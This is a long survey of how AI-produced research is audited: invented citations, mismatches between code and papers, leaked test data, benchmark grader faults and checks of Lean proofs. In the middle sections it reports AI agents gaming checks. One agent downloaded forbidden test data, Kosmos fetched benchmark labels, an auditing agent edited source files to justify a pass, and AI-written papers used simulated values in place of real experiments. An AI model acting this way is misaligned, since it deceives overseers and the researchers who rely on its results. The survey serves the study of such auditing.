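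By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. It was 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, those four collections would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. This method estimates a total but can't identify which references are invented.

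Existing screening stops few non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained after publication. Most affected papers contain only a few, so an auditor who looks up a handful of references will usually miss them.

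ACL (2026), a leading conference on language technology, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers it had already accepted. An automated system flagged possible cases, and senior organizers confirmed them before rejecting the papers.

That confirmation was necessary, judging by how the available tools perform. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Of these, 33 had a problem, which could be an invented work or just a wrong author, venue or identifier. The rates below come from their counts:

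| Tool | Problem references caught | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

Problems are rarer in ordinary papers, so false alarms would far outnumber real problems there. If 10 of every 1,000 references had a problem, then at the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch nearly all 10 but would also flag about 500 sound references. The test references came from only three documents, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

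The false alarms also make some published counts hard to interpret. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably invented. RefChecker's developers ran the tool on accepted papers, and one scan cost about four cents per paper. They counted only non-existent works and substantially wrong author lists, and they searched the web again for unresolved cases. Both steps should reduce false alarms, but the remaining cases are still unconfirmed.

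A closer check can greatly reduce a count of suspicious references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 in computing-education papers, and only 30 remained after a deliberately cautious manual check.

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to a source. He repeated the audit in November and found that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented (İlter, 2026, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*). The first audit had read the references from PDF files. Text extraction lost some of the spaces between words, so the program joined identifiers to the text that followed, and the identifiers no longer worked. The second audit used the authors' source files instead.

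The first audit also missed invented references. It extracted no references from 16 of the papers, and those papers contained nine of the 13 invented ones.

Nine of the 13 were "chimeric", meaning they combined parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. For example, one paper cited the well-known Self-Refine method with its correct arXiv identifier but invented authors and extra words in the title. Looking up the identifier would seem to confirm this reference. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the others by reading the entries.

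Lookups need the "unverifiable" verdict too. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked 40,840 citations written by language models, including court opinions that academic databases don't cover. The researchers looked these opinions up in CourtListener, a database of US case law, and recorded any they couldn't match as unverifiable. Otherwise, they would have counted real but obscure opinions as fabrications. Across all subjects, they recorded 35.4% of the citations as unverifiable.

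### Does it support the sentence?

A citation can point to a real source that doesn't support the sentence citing it, and this seems to be far more common than citing a source that doesn't exist. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 review by Jergas and Baethge of medical journal articles, which people wrote long before language models were available. The review estimated that 11.9% of the citations examined seriously misrepresented their source, and that 25.4% were wrong when minor errors were included.

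Looking up a reference can confirm that it exists, but not that the paper describes it accurately. When Nguyen and Bagci ran ScientistCrew's checks on a paper from an early version of the system, all nine references existed, although one had the wrong year. The agent that audits citations found that two were misleading. For example, one sentence said that a method called MentorNet selects training examples with small errors, but MentorNet learns how much weight to give each example.

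They then tested this auditor by changing five citations, in four sentences of a finished paper, to real but unsuitable sources. For instance, a sentence about robust loss functions now cited a paper on loss correction, a different way of handling mislabeled data. In each of three runs, the auditor flagged all five and raised no false alarms on six unchanged citations. It also explained what each wrongly cited paper was about and usually suggested the right one.

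This result is promising, but the test was very small. Repeating the audit shows that the auditor is consistent, but there were still only five errors, all in one paper. An auditor that caught just 55% of such errors would have about a one in twenty chance of catching all five, and one with a 39% false-alarm rate would have about the same chance of passing all six sound citations. Swapping in a different paper also creates a fairly obvious mismatch, often visible from the abstract alone.

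The auditor reads only abstracts. Reading whole papers brings another difficulty, because the full text is often unavailable. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool that downloads each cited paper, looks for the relevant passage and judges whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The tool obtained the full text for 57.6% of 992 references. The share was 86% in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine, largely because of paywalls.

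The tool also had trouble finding the right passage in full papers. It located the passage in 98% of cases when searching abstracts, but in only 68% when searching full papers. In a separate comparison, the same model's verdicts were 72–73% accurate when the researchers supplied the relevant passages and 59–64% accurate when the model relied on the tool's search.

On eight complete manuscripts, RefVerifier's verdicts agreed with a human annotator's 71% of the time. In most disagreements, the tool was too cautious, answering "partially supported" where the annotator chose "supported". Nearly all the citations in these manuscripts were sound, so the 71% is a poor measure of how well the tool catches bad ones. Feedback from the 11 reviewers who tried RefVerifier also showed that when the tool could reach only the first pages of a paywalled paper, it sometimes answered "not supported" instead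 of reporting that it couldn't read the rest.

AI models have trouble classifying some misrepresentations of sources, even when given the right passage. Liu and colleagues gave eight models 1,453 citations, each with the relevant passage from the source, and asked them to name the type of error, if any. The researchers had created most of the errors by altering correct citations. With extended reasoning on, the models did best when the source was unrelated to the claim, with F1 scores of 0.92–0.99. They scored only 0.28–0.53 when a citation overgeneralized a finding, such as by applying a result about Twitter to all social media, and 0.19–0.43 when the source supported only part of the claim.

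A low score here could mean that a model noticed the problem but gave it the wrong name. Liu and colleagues report that the models were much better at separating correct citations from incorrect ones, with an average F1 of about 0.95. But their figures are inconsistent. For one model, Qwen-3.6-Plus, they report an F1 of 0.86 on correct citations and an average of 0.96 across correct and incorrect ones, when even a perfect score on incorrect citations would bring the average to only 0.93. Until they explain the difference, it isn't clear how many of the subtler errors the models missed altogether.

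The models also had trouble with some errors that look easy to catch, such as a citation that names the wrong software. Their reasoning showed that they tended to correct the name as they read and then judge the corrected sentence. If an auditor had to quote both the citing sentence and the source exactly, a person could at least compare the two names side by side.

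## Checking code and experiments

A number can match the raw results even though the experiment was wrong. To find such errors, an auditor has to read the code and, where possible, rerun it. Software that people will use directly needs the same attention, though the auditor often starts with existing tests.

### Five checks on research code

An auditor of research code can ask five questions, in this order:

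1. Does the code run?
2. Does it reproduce the reported results?
3. Does it implement the method that the paper describes?
4. Did test data leak into development?
5. Did the researchers drop unfavorable runs?

The first two are mostly mechanical, and the last usually needs the full trace. The audit can continue if one step fails. For example, if the code won't run, the auditor can still read it and compare it with the paper.

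Even the first question requires a rule about which repairs an agent may make. ReAgent, the auditing system that Shen and colleagues built, may correct a file path or install missing software, but it may not change the algorithm or the experiment. Without that limit, an agent could get a broken program running by turning it into a different program. ReAgent completed the experiments in 73 of 96 repositories.

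A failed rerun doesn't prove that a result is false. One repository reported an image-quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent got only 30.66. The file that should have held a trained model contained a web page, so ReAgent could run the final evaluation but not the steps before it. It recorded the result as "blocked" rather than "mismatched".

The auditor can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues gave the same job to Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent. One repository reported an improvement from 99.31 to 99.42. Codex ran a simplified version of the experiment to save computing time and wrongly concluded that the improvement couldn't be verified. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42.

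### When the code does something else

Only 33 of the 96 repositories reproduced their reported results, and eight of those 33 did so with code that didn't match the report. An auditor that only reran experiments would have passed all eight. In one mismatched repository, the report said an error fell from 0.1829 to 0.1539 because the model accounted for how likely each person was to receive a treatment, but the code used a different technique.

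*ScientistOne* (2026), which includes an audit of 75 papers, describes a more extreme case. A paper presented a system called STAR with three distinctive parts: a compact binary encoding for detecting conflicts between transactions, a fast approximate cost model, and even spacing of the transactions most likely to conflict. The code contained none of them. For example, it used ordinary Python sets instead of the binary encoding and ran the full simulator at every step instead of the cost model.

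Smaller mismatches are harder to interpret. The feedback tool in *PaperDoctor* (2026) issues only a warning if a paper names one training algorithm and the configuration file names a close variant, because the file may be out of date. It reports an error if a component is missing from the code.

*SciCoQA* (2026) measures how often language models notice such discrepancies. It contains 92 real ones, taken from GitHub and published attempts to reproduce papers, and 543 synthetic ones. GPT-5, a 2025 model, found 70.0% of the synthetic discrepancies but only 41.3% of the real ones. Seven other models also did worse on the real ones, though sometimes by only a few points, and none found half of the real ones. Newer models may well do better, but the gap is still a reason to be careful with detection rates based on planted errors, because natural errors seem harder to spot.

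GPT-5 found 70.1% of the cases where the code lacked something the paper described, but only 51.6% of the cases where the paper left out something the code did. An auditor who works only from the paper's claims has little reason to look for an undisclosed step. The system in *Dude* (2026) therefore looks in the code for each thing the audited paper describes, then makes a separate pass that starts from the code.

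### Leaked test data and missing runs

Test data should measure how a model performs on data not used to develop it. Shen and colleagues therefore count even using test data to choose a random seed as leakage. They found seven cases of leakage in the 96 repositories, making it the second most common mismatch after substantial differences between the described and actual method (ten cases). Rerunning the code won't reveal a leak, because the rerun reproduces the inflated score.

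Telling an agent not to use test data doesn't guarantee that it won't. In *DiscoveryAgent*'s protein-mutation project, an agent downloaded test data despite being forbidden to. After restoring the project, the developers had the audit agent also check the later rounds, and it found no further access to the test data.

The developers also dropped Kosmos from a comparison on the same task because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. If an agent had internet access, the auditor should check what it downloaded as well as the code it wrote.

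Dropped runs are harder to find because the run the researchers kept may still reproduce. For *FARS* (2026), a paper on a system that produces research papers at scale, reviewers compared the claims in the system's papers with the code, logs and raw outputs. The most common problem was flawed experimental design, at 22.7%, which includes suppressing unfavorable runs and changing more than one thing at a time in a comparison.

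### How many AI-written papers contain mismatches

*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) counts "fabrications", defined as discrepancies between the method in the paper and what the code does, or between the reported results and those obtained by running the code. "Mismatch" is a better term, because "fabrication" usually implies intent and this definition also covers ordinary bugs and copying errors.

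A coding agent first lists the paper's numerical results and figures as separate claims. For each claim, it reads the code and any saved logs, and runs the code if reading isn't enough to decide. It then gives the claim one of six verdicts: verified, data mismatch, experiment mismatch, result mismatch, unverifiable because the code is missing, or unverifiable because the evidence is insufficient. If a claim has several mismatches, the agent records the one that occurred earliest in the experiment.

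Six AI researchers checked the agent's flags on 30 papers. With Claude Code as the agent, 142 of 144 flags were correct (98.6%). With Codex, 270 of 337 were correct (80.1%). Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the main study because they considered false accusations especially harmful.

That choice probably cost them many real mismatches. Codex found 270 in the same papers, so if the two agents divided the papers into claims in a similar way, Claude Code caught at most 53%. Chen and colleagues didn't measure the detection rate, because finding every mismatch by hand would have taken too much work. The rates they report are therefore likely to be too low:

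| Source of papers | Year | Papers | Papers with at least one mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 2024 | 30 | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 2025 | 30 | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2025 | 27 | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 2025 | 27 | 81.5% |
| FARS | 2026 | 30 | 10.0% |

Agents4Science was a conference for papers with an AI as the main author, usually with some human help. Of the 54 submissions to it in the sample, 70.4% contained at least one mismatch.

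FARS, the newest system, did far better than the others, with mismatches in only 0.4% of its claims. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models and a more elaborate system of agents explain the improvement. But their method doesn't look for dropped runs or unfair comparisons, which were the most common problems reviewers found in FARS papers.

Across all 144 papers, the agent verified 50.0% of 6,978 claims, found mismatches in 21.2%, and couldn't verify the other 28.8%. The last two figures shouldn't be added together, because claims the agent couldn't verify may still be correct. *Beyond fabrication* tested a different checker on agent-written papers and found that most of the claims it couldn't certify were traceable to a source.

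Most mismatches were in the experiment. In 44.6% of these, the code used simulated or typed-in values in place of part of the experiment. One submission reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its script had started from a fixed value of 0.85 and added random noise. In 85.9% of the mismatches in the result, the reported value contradicted a saved log, an error an auditor can catch without running anything. For example, one FARS paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but its results file gave 2.2.

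The conference's AI reviews raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 mismatched claims that Chen and colleagues found in its papers. When they did, it was usually because the paper contradicted itself, and only 4.1% of them pointed to a difference between the paper and the code.

### What auditors find by running the code

Shen and colleagues tested three auditors on their 96 repositories, all using the same underlying model, GPT-5.4. People had found a mismatch between report and code in 28 of the repositories. The counts below follow from the published rates:

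| Auditor | Mismatched repositories caught | Other repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 of 28 (82%) | 16 of 68 (24%) |
| Codex | 19 of 28 (68%) | 47 of 68 (69%) |
| Adapted version of Luo and colleagues' auditor | 28 of 28 (100%) | 66 of 68 (97%) |

The adapted auditor caught everything by flagging nearly every repository. Luo and colleagues had designed it for a different task, finding specific pitfalls.

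ReAgent was better at judging whether results reproduced than at judging whether the code matched the report. It was right about 87 of the 96 repositories (91%) on the first question and 75 (78%) on the second. An auditor that always answered "not reproduced" would have been right about 63 repositories, and one that always answered "no mismatch" would have been right about 68, so ReAgent beat a fixed guess by 24 repositories on the first question but only seven on the second. A likely reason is that a rerun gives the auditor a number to compare, whereas checking a method requires judging whether the code fairly implements the report's description.

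In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) compared an auditing agent called MechEvalAgent with human auditors on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by studying its internal parts. Agents had produced 20 of the projects and people had produced ten. MechEvalAgent used a checklist to assess whether the claims were consistent with the evidence, whether the code ran and the results reproduced, and whether the findings held for new models or data. Three of the researchers used the same checklist, with one researcher auditing each project.

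MechEvalAgent and the people agreed on more than 80% of the answers. The agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that the people identified (77%) and reported another 51 that they had missed. When it couldn't run the code, agreement fell to about 45% and it gave too many projects failing marks.

One of the 51 concerned a correlation of 0.66 that came out as 0.72 in the rerun. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human reviewer had noticed nothing wrong. In another project, a person criticized an agent for switching to a different model without justification, but the code switched models only if the first one failed to load.

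The people also found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, one report gave an effect of +0.13 for a whole set of language tasks, but the figure came from translation alone.

The count of 51 may be somewhat too high. The researchers rated MechEvalAgent's findings themselves, and only one person examined each project. They ran the agent three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one, which catches more errors but raises more false alarms. In early runs, the agent edited source files to justify a pass, and it occasionally altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. The researchers restricted its access to files and monitored changes. People took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for agent-made projects and about an hour for human-made ones.

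Some problems in work published by people also emerge only when someone reruns it. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) had an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 reproduce 111 computational physics papers that used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that simulates materials from the behavior of their electrons. The agent read each paper, planned and ran the calculations, and compared the results. Huang had asked it only to reproduce the papers, but it raised substantive concerns about the methods in roughly 42% of them. It raised 85 of its 88 criticisms only after running a calculation.

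This is good evidence that rerunning calculations turns up problems, but weaker evidence that reading doesn't, because nobody asked the agent to criticize the papers as it read. The 42% is also a rate of concerns, not confirmed errors. Huang looked more closely at one case, a *Nature Communications* paper on simulated transistors. The agent listed 14 concerns about the physics and wrote a six-page comment revising the paper's main result.

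### What passing tests leaves open

When software is the product, the auditor has a description of what it should do and usually a set of tests, but there may be no paper to compare it with. Tests cover only what somebody thought to check, so a program that passes them may still miss a requirement or break other code. Passing is also weak evidence that other programmers can maintain the code or that it follows the project's conventions.

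METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified to measure how much this matters. In this benchmark, a model fixes a real issue in an open-source project and an automated grader runs tests on the fix. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted.

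The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much merge decisions vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, others broke unrelated code, and some didn't fix the issue.

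These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, released in 2025. Among these, the newer Anthropic models wrote better code, and more of their remaining failures were about the quality of the code rather than whether it worked. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a fix after a reviewer's comments. METR says better prompting might solve many of the problems.

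The fixes were also small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR comparison used changes averaging more than 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the changes.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail. METR saw little of this in SWE-bench Verified, where the grader had rejected a valid fix for one of 27 issues. *Veritas* (2026) found more grading errors in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Of the 82 tasks it audited, 27 had a grader that accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One grader looked for five text patterns in the submitted program, and a single line of code that never ran was enough to pass.

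*Veritas* ran test answers through the graders to confirm these faults. Its first pass had produced 715 findings that cited real code, but only 158 survived an independent attempt to refute them. Most of the rejected findings described something the graders' designers had intended, or exaggerated how serious a fault was.

Maintainers, too, can approve software that doesn't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Nearly half changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Most of the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them wasn't evidence of an improvement. An auditor checking a claim about speed should time both versions.

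### How well AI reviews code

Many organizations now use AI to review code after it is tested. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the survey.

Human review, meanwhile, has become less detailed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI research projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

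Current models make few mistakes when checking short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six recent models judged whether short Python and Java programs met a written requirement. When they gave only a verdict, they caught 99.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix, they caught 99.2% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones.

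If 10 of every 100 programs were buggy, reviewers giving only a verdict would flag nearly all 10, along with about three correct programs. Asking for explanations and fixes would add two more false alarms. That seems worthwhile, because 93.1% of the fixes for buggy programs passed the tests, and a developer can use the explanation to check the verdict. For example, one model traced a faulty greatest-common-divisor function through a specific input, showed that it would repeat the same step forever, and corrected the order of two arguments.

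Farrag repeated an earlier experiment by Jin and Chen, whose models had rejected an average of 60.7% of correct programs when asked to explain and fix them. Under the original scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3%. The rest of the drop to 5.9% came from correcting the benchmark. Its code for one large set of programs defined the tests but never ran them, so some programs labeled correct were buggy. The original scoring counted the models' correct rejections of these programs as false alarms.

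Low false-alarm rates don't carry over to every kind of code. In a study Farrag cites, 12 current models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs.

Finding a bug in a real pull request is much harder. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took bugs that programmers had fixed and traced the faulty lines back to the pull requests that had last changed them. They had AI systems review 174 of those pull requests and checked whether any comment identified the known bug. The best two systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews, found about a third of all the bugs and almost half of the most serious ones.

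Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, but the models judging the reviews rated 78.0% of its comments useful. A team that judged the tool only by how useful its comments were could overestimate how many bugs it was catching.

The gap between 99% and 33% probably has several causes. Farrag's reviewers were newer, and they answered a yes-or-no question about a short program with a written requirement. A reviewer of a pull request has to work out what the change should do and then find a problem that could be in any of several files. Some misses may also be wrongly counted against the reviewers, because the pull request that last changed a line isn't always the one that introduced the bug.

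Commercial tools fall in between. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 50 pull requests in which experts had labeled 136 issues. The median tool found 46.7% of the issues, and 44.5% of its comments matched one. The true share of valid comments is probably higher, because the experts missed some problems. At least three tools raised each of 41 concerns that weren't on the experts' list.

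Zhang and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 pull requests on GitHub, counting a tool's comment as correct if the developer acted on it. By this measure, 75.5% of the most precise tool's comments were correct in spring 2026, and the highest detection rate was 49.9%. But developers ignore some good suggestions, and a bug that neither the tool nor the developer noticed doesn't count as a miss. Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools were in the comparison.

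The size of the change mattered more than anything else Zhang and colleagues measured. The tools' average F1 score was nearly 28 percentage points lower for pull requests of at least 1,000 lines than for those of 50 lines or fewer, mainly because the tools missed more issues. The decline was similar for every tool, so switching tools is unlikely to help much. Asking coding agents to submit their work in smaller pieces might help more, although the researchers didn't test whether splitting a large change makes its bugs easier to find.

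## Checking mathematical proofs

Formal proofs suit mechanical auditing best because a program can check every step against rules that everyone accepted in advance. But somebody still has to make sure that the program checked the right theorem.

### What a proof assistant checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that mathematicians leave the checking to programs called proof assistants. Lean, the most popular proof assistant, has a small core program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. New proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems already proved in Lean.

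Formalizing a proof used to take far too long for routine auditing. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean code.

The kernel can't tell whether a formal statement is the one its author had in mind. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, illustrate this with a well-known inequality. If a and b are at least 0, then

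√(ab) ≤ (a + b) ÷ 2

For any two positive numbers, the square root of their product is at most their average. For 2 and 8, for example, this gives 4 ≤ 5. Suppose an agent writes a formal version of this theorem that requires both numbers to be at least 1. The proof checker Lean will accept a correct proof of that version, even though it doesn't cover a pair like ½ and 2. Lean's output would not show that part of the original theorem is missing.

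Mickus and Petkevičius also audited ten linked projects on faster ways to multiply whole numbers. Five had the status "Proved", but only three of those proved the full claim. The other two proved special cases with particular constants filled in.

### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a theorem, particularly if an AI wrote the code. They appear in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Nine days later, they had a prominent use. Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions within a day:

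| Question | Test | Result for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Read the statement and the definitions it depends on | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Compile all of it | Dozens of people did, and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Put the statement in a separate file that uses only trusted definitions, and compare it with what the code proves | Two independent tools found an exact match |
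| Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel? | Recheck the exported proof with other kernels | Lean's own kernel and several others accepted it |

Only the first question needs a person who knows the mathematics, and it can be easy to get wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because a statement doesn't need a proof to compile. People would probably notice an error like this when nobody could prove the theorem. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof.

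Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom has proved a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Buzzard wrote the post, he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, presumably because most wrong definitions would have made the theorem false.

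The second question can be hard to answer for practical reasons. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also recommends compiling AI-written code in a sandbox, because the code could in theory delete files.

Lean code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and an auditor should normally see only three standard ones. Comparing the theorem with a separate copy of the statement also guards against code that changes the meaning of a term. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this comparison for any AI-written proof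 that nobody has reviewed.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an AI-written website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, based on the four questions. Two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean. After repairs, six kernels accepted all 26. But agents that compared the site's text with the files found 13 statements that claimed more than the files proved. The kernels could not have caught any of these, because the errors were in the English text rather than the Lean code.

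### Can AI auditors check the statement?

AI auditors can find mistakes that experts have missed in formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal. They reviewed each statement by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra audit it. The audits revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements.

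In seven other cases, the formal version was fine but the published theorem was false as written, usually because it left out a trivial assumption. For example, one theorem's upper limit on a positive number included the logarithm of a quantity. If that quantity is 1, its logarithm is 0, which makes the upper limit zero and the theorem false.

The mathematicians confirmed the AI findings by hand and fixed the problems before releasing the dataset. By 2 October, outside groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. These proofs are good evidence that the 40 statements aren't false, but some could still be too weak.

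AI models are less dependable at certifying that a statement is faithful to the original. Mickus and Petkevičius cite the LeanTrail evaluation, in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol never accepted a weakened statement, but it recognized only 52.4% of the faithful ones. A team could use a model as cautious as GPT-6 Sol to approve about half of its faithful statements, but people would have to read everything else.

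### Is Lean itself reliable?

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Paulson (2026) explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that the proof exploited a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept an invalid proof. Kumar hadn't found an exception to the conjecture. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof.

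Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants for decades, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. This weakens the argument for relying on a second checker alone.

According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers have since added a command that rechecks a project with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that no bug in its code can make it accept a proof of a contradiction. Lean's original kernel checked con-leche's proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent.

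Con-leche could still fail because of a bug in the software that compiles or runs it. The developers therefore wrote a second version in another language, Rust, and proved that it follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to affect both versions. Size may be the biggest remaining difficulty. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running outside kernels won't scale that far.

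Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, considers whether Lean's underlying logic is reliable. Most mathematicians learn set theory as the foundation of their subject, but Lean uses type theory. Hales is reassured by a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate each system into the other, with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) states more exactly that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if set theory with those extra assumptions is. A mathematician who accepts that version of set theory therefore has no separate reason to worry about Lean's logic.

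The Collatz bug was a programming mistake in the kernel, which a sound logical theory can't prevent. But Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports only a short spike in such bugs, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner, who created con-leche, has yet to see an agent try to exploit one without being asked. When a proof passes several kernels, including a verified one, a misstated theorem now seems more likely than an invalid proof.

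### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. More than a month after the release, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers still hadn't been through all four tests, although he had no reason to expect them to fail.

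Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code instead proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the main result.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before finishing some of the formalizations. Still, a reader who assumed that the accompanying Lean code proved the headline result would have been wrong for one theorem in eight.

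The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that all three depended on one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. A sign error can break a proof that needs two quantities to cancel. If the proof uses 5 − 5 = 0 but the correct sign is a plus, the total is 10, and any later step that needs a zero fails.

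Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step if the papers had come with complete formal proofs. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) were withdrawn, but this isn't an error rate, because people had examined only some of the papers and the three withdrawals had the same cause.

### Auditing a proof written in prose

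Most proofs are still written in ordinary mathematical prose, which leaves out steps that an expert can fill in. An auditor has to decide whether a missing step is routine or a real gap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of language models and a benchmark for finding problems in mathematics papers, points out that AI-written arguments can be especially hard to judge. Language models make few surface mistakes, so a paper they write can read well but contain a fundamental error that takes an expert a long time to find. Models that audit proofs also tend to confuse serious errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols.

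The system in *Agent-Based Auditing of Mathematical Proofs in Research Papers* maps how a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems depend on one another. It then checks the individual proofs, looks for inconsistencies across the paper and searches for counterexamples. If an auditor finds an error in a lemma, the map shows which theorems depend on it.

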